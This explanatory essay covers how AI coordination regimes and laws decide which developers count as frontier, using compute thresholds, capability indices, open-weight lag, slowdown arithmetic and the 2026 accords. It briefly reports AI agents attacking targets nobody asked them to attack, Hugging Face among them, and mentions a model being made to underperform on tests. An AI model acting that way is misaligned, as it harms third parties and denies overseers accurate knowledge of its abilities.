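# Deciding which AI developers count as frontier developers as the field changes

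## What makes a developer "frontier" and why the group changes

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Governments have begun to impose duties on these companies. California, New York and the European Union, for example, require them to document the risks of their models and report serious incidents. Some proposals go much further, and the strictest would limit how fast developers may build more capable systems. A coordination regime is an agreement or law under which several AI developers accept common duties. Every such regime needs a rule for identifying its covered developers, the companies it obliges or expects to take part.

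It is hard to write a rule for which developers count as frontier because the group changes within months, and some companies join it in ways that have little to do with how lawmakers first described it.

### How developers make these models

These models are foundation models. A developer trains one on broad data, and people then adapt it to many tasks, from writing software to summarising contracts. The model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how an input becomes an output. Training means adjusting those numbers.

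Pre-training comes first and has traditionally cost the most. The developer has the model predict each next fragment of an enormous body of text, and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the errors. After trillions of fragments, the model has learned a lot of grammar, facts and programming, but all it does is continue text. The developer then makes it more useful through fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour it wants, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader can be a person, another model, or a program that checks whether a piece of code runs. Developers often call everything after pre-training "post-training". A company can do the post-training on a model that another company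 pre-trained, which complicates any rule written for models with a single developer.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, compares it to counting how often the beads move on an abacus. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. (FLOP/s, which looks similar, is a speed: operations per second.) A common rule of thumb for pre-training is six operations per parameter per fragment of text, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments of training text needs about

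6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

Runs of this size use thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Many developers rent the chips from a compute provider, a company that sells access to computing power for training or running models.

A developer can also get a capable model without paying for all of that. In distillation, it trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to many questions, which transfers some of the stronger model's abilities at lower cost. It can also start from open weights, which are model parameters that some developers publish for anyone to download, run and modify. Open weights fall short of open source in the usual sense. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the account of the training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. But other developers can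 still build on the weights, and the developer that published them can't recall the copies.

### Two meanings of "frontier"

"Frontier" is ordinarily a relative term. Sexton defines frontier models as the most advanced and capable at a given time, and counted seven in May 2026, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. A model leaves the category when enough better ones appear, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

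Laws usually define "frontier" by a fixed threshold, a number above which a rule applies. Maldonado explains in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that California, New York and Illinois set the threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute, while the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25. The EU's AI Act also uses a relative standard, defining "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models.

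The two meanings diverge over time for two reasons, which have opposite effects. The first is that developers keep using more compute, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models, including ones well behind the leaders. This leads to over-inclusion, the error of binding developers who do not matter to the rule's purpose. No model on the market had crossed 10^26 when the Biden administration first used that figure in 2023. Maldonado cites a projection that more than 200 notable models will exceed it by 2030.

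Meanwhile developers learn to get the same capability from less compute, and capable models slip under the threshold. This is under-inclusion. Estimates from the research group Epoch AI show how large the effect already is. Its Capabilities Index combines results from many tests on one scale:

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
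| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

A training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, used alone, would include GPT-4 but exclude DeepSeek-V3.2, a much stronger model that took about a fifth of the compute. A threshold of 10^26 would include Grok 4 but exclude GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship at the time. Kimi K2.5 roughly matched Grok 4 half a year later with less than one eightieth of the estimated compute. Epoch marks its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as rough, but an error of a factor of two or three would not account for an eightyfold difference.

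The relative meaning of "frontier" is not necessarily the right one for law. A developer can estimate its training compute before it starts a run, so it knows in advance whether a fixed compute threshold will apply, but whether its model will be among the best in the world depends on what its competitors release around the same time.

### The field in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI are clearly at the front. On 17 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and then Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are also the top two models in Epoch AI's separately compiled index (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

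Third place is much less settled. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Meta third, followed by SpaceXAI (which makes the Grok models), the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai, and then Google. Google rose from seventh to third in ten weeks with a new generation of Gemini models, but the index also had a major revision in that period, so some of the rise may come from the change in measurement. Still, a regime that had signed up "the three leading labs" in September would have included Meta and left out Google, which would have looked like a poor choice by November.

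Meta and SpaceXAI are the obvious members of the next tier among companies that mainly keep their weights private. Much of the rest of that tier publishes its weights. In September, Artificial Analysis listed models from the Chinese companies Z.ai, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek among the strongest open-weight models. Outside China, Meta and the French company Mistral have open-weight models, and Amazon released one called Ergo on 1 December.

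*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag from the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model reached the same score on a common scale. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, a lag of about three months. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. These lags grow by a day every day until the next release; Kimi's was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. They also leave out models that proprietary labs have built but not released, so the distance to the true frontier may be larger.

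Other estimates of overall capability are similar. Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models at four months for the first part of 2026, compared with about three months in an October 2025 estimate included in its *Open-weight models*. The lag seems to be longer for cyberattack and defence. Barry estimates six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, treating Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

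The shorter estimates may understate how far behind open-weight developers are, because anyone can train on the questions of a public test, on purpose or by accident. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzed seventeen tests, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. When Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index in October so that 60% of it rested on private questions or answers, the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12. The new version also has harder tests, so privacy probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

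The comparison that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo shows the same pattern for a single model. On DeepSWE, a public programming test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and beat every closed model in the table. On Amazon's private set of software tasks, Kimi scored 58.6 while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.3. Amazon drew those tasks from its own businesses, which is a reason to discount Ergo's good results on them, but the company had no obvious motive to favor Anthropic.

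The best open-weight developers appear to trail the leaders by three or four months on the usual measures and by perhaps twice that on tests they could not have prepared for. Even the longest of these estimates is under a year. A rule that covers only the leaders therefore leaves out companies that will soon match the leaders' current capabilities, including some that will make their model weights publicly available.

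New companies are harder to place, because a capability ranking can include a company only once it has a model to test. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, founded Discovery Loop with three colleagues in August 2026. By December the company had raised $1.2 billion in its first funding round (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). It had a founding team of 43 people and, according to Dean (2026) in *Our Seed Round*, was already running experiments at a scale comparable to much larger organisations. Mirendil, whose chief executive Behnam Neyshabur co-led a team at Google DeepMind, launched in June 2026 with $200 million and raised another $1 billion five months later (Rojas, 2026, *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*). Neither company existed publicly when Sexton drew up the list of seven frontier models in May. The list also did not include Moonshot, which by December led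 all open-weight developers.

### What moves companies in and out

Four forces do most of the work.

- **Distillation** lets a company approach the abilities of a stronger model without a training run of the same size. How much Chinese developers in particular owe to it is in dispute.
- **Open weights** give any company a capable starting point. It can add its own post-training and end up with a strong model that it never pre-trained.
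- **Cheaper compute** lowers the price of any given level of capability, through better chips and through methods that need fewer operations. Mirendil (2026) says that one researcher, working with AI agents, pre-trained a competitive coding model in three and a half months on less than $10 million of compute, which is far from proof that $10 million buys a frontier model but does show how few people a serious attempt now takes.
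- **New companies** appear when experienced researchers leave the large labs and investors back them at once, as with Discovery Loop and Mirendil.

The forces also combine. A new company can start from someone else's open weights, improve the model with distilled outputs and rent cheap compute for the rest, without needing anything like the giant training runs lawmakers had in mind in 2023.

### The decisions a regime faces

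Designing a regime that has to name the developers it covers involves several choices, and the early ones constrain the later ones. Governments have made much the same choices for decades in export controls, first by setting technical limits on what companies may sell abroad and then by listing specific companies and their subsidiaries, so there is a record of how well some of those choices worked over time.

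1. **What the list is for.** A duty to share incident reports and a limit on the pace of development call for different members, and until the purpose is clear nobody can say which omissions matter.
2. **Which test draws the line.** The main candidates are training compute, the size or spending of the company, and measured capability. A regime can also combine them.
3. **How to treat developers who build on others' models.** Distillation and open weights both separate the company that paid for the large training run from the company that ends up with the capability.
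4. **How to find developers who do not declare themselves.** A regime can keep a register, an official list on which developers or models must appear, and it can ask compute providers to report large customers.
5. **How to revise the line.** Someone needs the authority to move a threshold, admit a newcomer and release a company that has fallen behind, and needs to be able to use it at something like the speed at which Google went from seventh to third.

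## Deciding what the list is for

How broad a regime's membership must be depends mainly on how much companies outside it can affect its results. Some regimes are useful to their members regardless of who else joins, while in others a single outsider can cancel everything the members do. Incident reporting, audits and slowdowns differ greatly in this way.

### What each regime needs from its members

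An incident report describes how a model or its safeguards failed, so that others can avoid the same failure. Each report is useful on its own, so voluntary sharing is enough. If five companies share reports and a sixth refuses, the five lose only what the sixth would have told them. The companies that share reports don't all have to be frontier developers. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes how a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. One victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's models. A victim can report things that the agents' developer may have no way of seeing.

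If the list decides who receives confidential reports about unfixed weaknesses, including too many companies is probably worse than including too few, though neither does much harm. Each extra company that receives a report could leak it. Leaving companies out matters more if a government wants a reliable count of incidents, because the companies with the worst records have the most reason not to volunteer.

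Rivals can also take part in this kind of regime. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. They add that President Trump did not want to cooperate much further with China, on the grounds that the US was ahead.

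Audits serve a different purpose, catching dangerous models before they do damage. A list for audits should include the developers whose models could cause grave harm, whatever their rank. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei compared frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, and argued for binding rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator. The analogy supports broad coverage, because an aviation regulator does not exempt an airliner when faster ones exist. Likewise, a developer a year behind the leaders still needs an audit if last year's best models were dangerous.

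Auditing one developer is worthwhile even if nobody audits the next one. But wrongly leaving a developer off the list is a worse error than wrongly including one, because the harm from a missed model could be very large, and permanent if its weights are public. Including too many developers is still a mistake, because few people can do the most demanding form of audit well. It places outside evaluators inside the company, with offices, access badges and company laptops, as Huamani and Chan (2026) explain in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Sending these evaluators to companies with harmless models leaves fewer for the others. One way to avoid this is to ask many companies for documents and only a few to host evaluators.

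A slowdown needs much wider membership than either. Its members give up progress, and they get little for it if someone else makes that progress instead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the leading developers increasingly agree that a slowdown may be necessary, but that none can slow down alone without falling behind. Anthropic wrote in June that a pause would need several well-resourced labs in several countries. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes a market-leading company as expecting to slow down or pause "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so", provided that others could verify it.

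"At or near the frontier" is a membership rule, and everything depends on how near.

### How much time a slowdown can buy

Some simple arithmetic gives a rough answer. Suppose the members of a slowdown lead the best outsider by L months. They cut their pace to a fraction r of what it was, and the outsider carries on as before. After T months the members have made only rT months' worth of progress, so they have given up (1 − r)T months. The outsider draws level when

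(1 − r)T = L.

The left side is also how long the slowdown has delayed the frontier, compared with continuing at full speed. So when the outsider catches up, the delay is exactly L months, however the members spread out the slowdown. Members with a four-month lead who work at half speed stay ahead for eight months and delay the frontier by four. If they stop completely, the outsider catches up after four months, and the delay is still four months. A group cannot delay the frontier by more than its lead over the best developer it leaves out.

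Amodei thinks "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk. The strongest open-weight developers are Chinese, and even the longest estimates put them less than a year behind the leaders. A slowdown that excluded open-weight developers therefore could not provide the extra time Amodei hopes for.

This model is crude. Outsiders might slow down when the leaders do, since some of their progress comes from distilling the leaders' models or copying their methods. Export controls on chips could lengthen the lead, and unreleased models may already make it longer than it looks. But investors and researchers might move to whichever companies were still going at full speed, which would shorten the lead. It's hard to say how large these effects are, but they would have to be very large to stretch a lead of a few months to two years.

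In a slowdown, leaving out a company that belongs on the list is clearly a worse error than including one that doesn't. How much harm the second error does depends on what the regime limits. If it sets a ceiling on capability, it has little effect on a company far below the ceiling. If it limits how fast each company may improve, it also stops the followers from catching up, which protects the leaders' sales. Some of the strongest objections to the 2026 proposals were about this effect.

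### Who joined in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the option to slow down, and did not propose a list of companies that would have to. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi reports that OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies.

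Four companies accounted for 98% of the signatures. A copy of the list that the programmer akrolsmir (2026) saved on the day of publication has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Support inside Anthropic was evidently broad, but the list is weak evidence about support at companies with less advanced AI, some of which a slowdown would have to include.

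Amodei's essay of 12 September went further and proposed three steps, each with a different membership:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Anthropic committed to this alone and called on governments to require it of the others.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
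3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step fits the reasoning about audits, since a company can usefully begin alone. The second is harder to defend as a way of slowing down. It limits the pace but leaves out China's developers, so it could gain no more time than the democratic companies' lead over them. Amodei did not require the steps to happen strictly in order, and he wanted pacing to preserve America's lead, so the second step may make most sense as preparation for the third.

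Huamani and Chan report that Amodei also ranked possible global agreements by difficulty. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI systems that develop improved versions of themselves would be harder still. A broad slowdown or pause would be the hardest. One would expect this order if the need for complete membership makes agreements difficult, although problems with verification could also explain it.

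OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis all publicly agreed on the same day, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Altman promised that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. A few days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. The group that might one day limit the pace of AI development was forming through private contacts and social media posts, with no stated rule for who belonged to it.

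Two formal documents followed that autumn. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord that Duball calls the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using his preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies promised four voluntary steps, including internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model does what its developer intends), an independent external auditor, and a board committee to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

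The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security came out of a meeting that President Macron of France hosted on 9 November. Its signers agreed to work towards a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to share information about serious incidents. Developers of frontier models also committed to disclosing known risks and to having a way to shut their models down, including during training. The full text, reproduced in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), does not define a frontier model or its developer.

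| | Joint Commitment, 29 September | Paris Call, 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that signed both | Anthropic, OpenAI | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Companies that signed only this one | Google, Meta, Nvidia, SpaceXAI (as xAI) | Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Sakana AI, Synthesia |
| Governments | United States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway |

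The Paris column uses the list of six governments and ten companies in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which was still open to new endorsements. The list that Government.nl published a day later adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and omits Sakana AI, a Japanese company. These differences hardly matter for a voluntary declaration, but a binding agreement would need someone to keep the official list.

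Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both documents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) notes that Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments did not sign in Paris, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions. Amazon and the Chinese developers Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek are on neither list.

How much these gaps matter depends on the group's purpose. The Paris group is a reasonable start for sharing incident reports. It includes two leading developers and Hugging Face, which has first-hand experience of a serious incident. Including Synthesia, which makes video avatars, does no harm for that purpose. But Google's absence is a serious gap if the group is meant for auditing dangerous models.

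The White House group covers the American leaders better. Its most unusual member is Nvidia, which publishes some models but matters mainly as the dominant supplier of AI chips. Nvidia's signature adds little to an accord about monitoring and auditing models, but it could matter a lot in a slowdown, since a chip supplier can see, and to some extent control, who can train at scale. Amazon's absence is harder to explain by the list's purpose, since the company published Ergo only two months later.

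Neither group would come close to sustaining a slowdown, even if its members wanted one.

### Objections to choosing members by invitation

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to Amodei's plan because of who would write the rules. Huamani and Chan report that Gomez described the plan as one in which "a handful of the most powerful labs based in one country" would agree on standards and on how fast the technology should advance. Cohere competes with those labs, so Gomez has a commercial interest, but the objection does not depend on it. A limit that suits the leaders may be too expensive for their smaller competitors to meet. Cohere later signed the Paris Call, which suggests that Gomez objected to this group of labs and its powers more than to common commitments.

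In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In a narrower point also reported by Huamani and Chan, Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution said that independent auditing remains "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until companies settle and publish their commitments. A company that joins voluntarily can usually also leave, and would probably do so when an audit became inconvenient.

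On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers (Buist v. Anthropic). They allege that the companies broke section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US antitrust law against agreements that restrain trade. They argue that competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly give customers less for their money. They want an injunction and damages of three times the loss they can prove.

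The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. In their account, Amodei's essay was the offer and the other leaders' replies were the acceptance. Amodei had acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support, and suggested that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. Stan explains that the plaintiffs use Amodei's remarks as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's as evidence that they went ahead anyway. It is far from clear whether a court would treat an exchange of public posts as an agreement. Each company may also have announced changes it would have made alone.

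The plaintiffs' exceptions matter as much for membership as their complaint. According to Huamani, they don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They object to a private agreement among competitors. Adding companies to the agreement would not fix that, and might make it worse by leaving customers with fewer alternatives. A law that bound every developer meeting a stated test would avoid most of the problem, because the companies would be obeying the law rather than agreeing among themselves.

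An antitrust exemption looks unlikely for now. The Republican senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to one for companies this powerful. The Lawfare article argues that real and perceived antitrust risk discourages the labs from working together on safety in general, and that a coordinated pause is just the hardest case.

Developers in China have a different reason to distrust an invitation. Amodei presented pacing as a way to gain time without giving up America's lead. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he paired international coordination with "holding the line on export controls". A Chinese developer could reasonably see this as a request to slow down while staying behind. Huamani and Chan report that Amodei answered a similar American worry by arguing that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give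 up little strategic advantage, much as Cold War missile treaties left both countries with a deterrent. But those treaties set limits for the two sides together, and nobody had offered China's developers a part in writing the second step.

### The case for starting with a small group

The labs' best argument is that somebody has to begin. Duball reports that Trump opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse. Waiting for a rule that covers everyone could therefore mean doing nothing during the months Amodei thinks are the most dangerous. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote alongside his signature on *Pacing the Frontier* that the labs should start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

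A small group can also set an example. In the November essay, Amodei describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. Once a few candidates have done this, those companies become more interested in the practice. Amodei thinks the effect is strongest when the company setting the example also leads the market.

Events in autumn 2026 partly support this. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators on 12 September, OpenAI said within days that it would follow, and by the end of the month six companies had promised to work with external auditors. Other companies seem to have followed Anthropic's example, but Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had previously promised to. An external auditor who checks a company's controls may also have far less access than an embedded evaluator.

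The example may not carry over to a slowdown for a more basic reason. A company that hosts evaluators spends some money and gives up some privacy, but it may also find it easier to recruit. A company that slows down loses customers if its competitors don't follow, so the first to slow down loses the most. Amodei seems to accept this, since he committed Anthropic to the first step alone and left limits on pace to coordination. The November essay set out five principles for legislation, ranging from risk assessments and testing to speed limits on AI that improves itself and a limit on the overall pace. Amodei offered Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps towards such a law. On that view, a small group tries out a rule that will later cover everyone, which is much easier to defend than a small group setting the pace by itself.

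### A draft treaty that covers by rule

In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation, published a draft international agreement that names no companies. The institute has long warned that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything, could cause human extinction. The agreement would stop the development of superintelligence until people knew how to build it safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would apply the same limits to everyone in its territory.

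The limits are low. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and puts those between 10^22 and 10^24 under monitoring. It also requires monitoring of any cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s, a type of Nvidia processor that does about 10^15 operations per second. If the chips spend 40% of their capacity on useful work, a cluster of that size performs

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s,

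so it would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24. Someone who stayed just below the hardware limit could still train small models, but would need years to reach the banned level in secret.

The ban starts at a hundredth of the compute threshold in the American state laws. GPT-4 used about twenty times the permitted compute, and even DeepSeek-V3.2, which was trained with relatively little, used four times the limit. The monitoring would extend well beyond frontier developers to university laboratories and ordinary companies with about half a million dollars' worth of chips. It would also cover new companies such as Discovery Loop and Mirendil, which signed neither of the autumn's documents, once they had enough chips.

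As a rule for deciding who should share incident reports, this would be far too broad. It makes sense only for a regime that could fail if it missed one developer, which is why the drafters accept including too many. They acknowledge that the world would go without some useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections could expose sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would bear heavy costs. They also see some risk that authoritarian governments would abuse the system, though less than on the present course. Anyone who thinks the danger of superintelligence is small or distant will find these drawbacks far too great.

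Broad coverage does not make governments willing to join. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Huamani and Chan that a slowdown is possible in theory, but that the necessary coordination between companies and governments across countries is "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. The draft would require more than Amodei's plan does from two governments that had so far agreed on a channel for reporting incidents.

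## Drawing the line by training compute

Training compute is the most common legal test for a frontier model. The draft treaty and the American state laws both use it, though their thresholds differ by a factor of 100. The test is simple for a developer to apply, but it has quickly become outdated. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less compute to train than the American threshold.

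### Estimating the number

The rule of thumb for pre-training is usually written

C ≈ 6ND,

where C is the training compute, N the number of active parameters and D the number of tokens, or fragments of training text. The six has a simple explanation. To predict a token, the model multiplies by each parameter and adds up the results, which takes about two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with 500 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens therefore needs

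6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 10^26 FLOP.

The word "active" matters because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion for each token has N = 50 billion, so training it takes a twentieth of the compute it would take if every parameter were active.

The other method multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran. Under the assumptions used for the draft treaty's chip limit, about 29,000 H100s would take 100 days to reach 10^26 operations. This estimate is less precise than it looks because the same chip runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and outsiders often don't know which format a developer used.

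Outsiders often don't know a model's parameter count, its training tokens or the chips used to train it. Epoch AI then infers the training compute from test scores, using curves fitted to models whose compute is known. When it checked the method by hiding each known figure in turn and predicting it, the predictions were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25, but Epoch's estimate from test scores was 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it.

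### Where the thresholds came from

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations. It required companies to report to the government on "dual-use foundation models", which it first described by the dangerous things they could do. The compute threshold was meant as a placeholder until the Department of Commerce could write fuller technical conditions, as the Institute for Law & AI explains in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. Models trained mainly on biological sequences had a lower threshold of 10^23 operations.

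GPT-4, the best-known model of the day, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The order's general threshold was roughly five times higher, so it would cover the next generation of models but not existing products. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the number arbitrary, and Maldonado finds no strong technical basis for it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then state lawmakers had begun using the same figure.

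California's first attempt, SB 1047, shows that its drafters expected a fixed compute threshold to become outdated. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. As training became more efficient, this second test would have covered models trained with less compute. After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced the second test with a requirement that training also cost more than $100 million. The Institute for Law & AI points out that this reversed the safeguard, which had kept the law from missing capable models and now kept it from covering cheap ones. Governor Newsom vetoed the amended bill.

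The law that California did pass, SB 53, kept the 10^26 threshold without either addition. New York's RAISE Act originally had a $100 million cost floor and a provision on distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 replaced both with California's language. Illinois followed with a matching law, and a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, uses the same threshold. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three state laws and groups them together.

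| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What counts | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | Compute used to train the model | A duty to report to the government |
| California, New York, Illinois | 10^26 | The original run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | The model is a frontier model by definition |
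| EU AI Act | 10^25 | All training compute, including fine-tuning | A presumption of systemic risk, which the developer can rebut |

California's law, as posted on the California Department of Technology's website, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. It counts compute that the developer intends to use as well as compute already used, so the law can apply before the model is finished. The heaviest duties also depend on the developer's revenue.

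The EU's threshold is ten times lower than the American states' but, unlike theirs, it allows exceptions in both directions. A developer above it can try to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the European Commission can designate a model below it.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

The best argument for using training compute is that it gives developers advance notice, so they can prepare their risk documents before the model exists. A capability test can't do this, because nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until it is built.

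Compute is also hard to dispute because a developer's logs record how many chips it used and for how long, whereas lawyers can argue for years about whether a model poses "a serious risk to security". The Institute for Law & AI considers training compute a better proxy than the number of parameters or the amount of data alone, because it follows performance more closely and is harder to manipulate. A developer could hide a model's ability by making it do badly on a test, but it would have to use less compute to fall below a compute threshold.

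When the Department of Technology recommends changes to SB 53's definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how complicated that is to work out, and whether anyone else can verify the answer. Compute does well on the first two criteria, but it is much harder to verify than its reputation suggests because most leading developers treat the figure as a trade secret. An inspector with access to the training logs could settle a dispute, but the state laws rely first on developers to calculate their own compute.

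### How many models are above the lines

The best public count is from mid-2025, when Epoch AI listed 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and 22 more that it could not rule out. The 33 models come from twelve developers. Most are obvious names, such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, but the list also includes Huawei, Inflection and the Saudi oil company Aramco. A regime that covered only the developers on this list would have included Aramco and left out DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose models soon rivaled the leaders'.

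Only two of the 33 models had estimates above 10^26: Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. The largest estimate for an OpenAI model was 6.4 × 10^25, for GPT-4.5. Errors of a factor of two are normal, so an outsider could not have said with confidence whether OpenAI had trained any frontier models under California's definition. In May 2026, Sexton still put the number of models believed to be above 10^26 at only a handful.

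Earlier forecasts pointed to fast growth. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first estimates the compute used in the largest training run of each future year from spending on chips, the chips' speed per dollar and the length of the run. If past trends continue, that compute grows 4.6-fold a year. Epoch then assumes that each year's other models are distributed below the largest one as they were from 2010 to 2024 and that the number of notable models grows by 18% a year, and counts how many exceed each threshold.

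| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 |

These figures count models, not companies, and include only models that are public and notable. Models built on the same pre-training run count once, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek made from it, are a single entry. A law that treated each release as a separate model would count more models.

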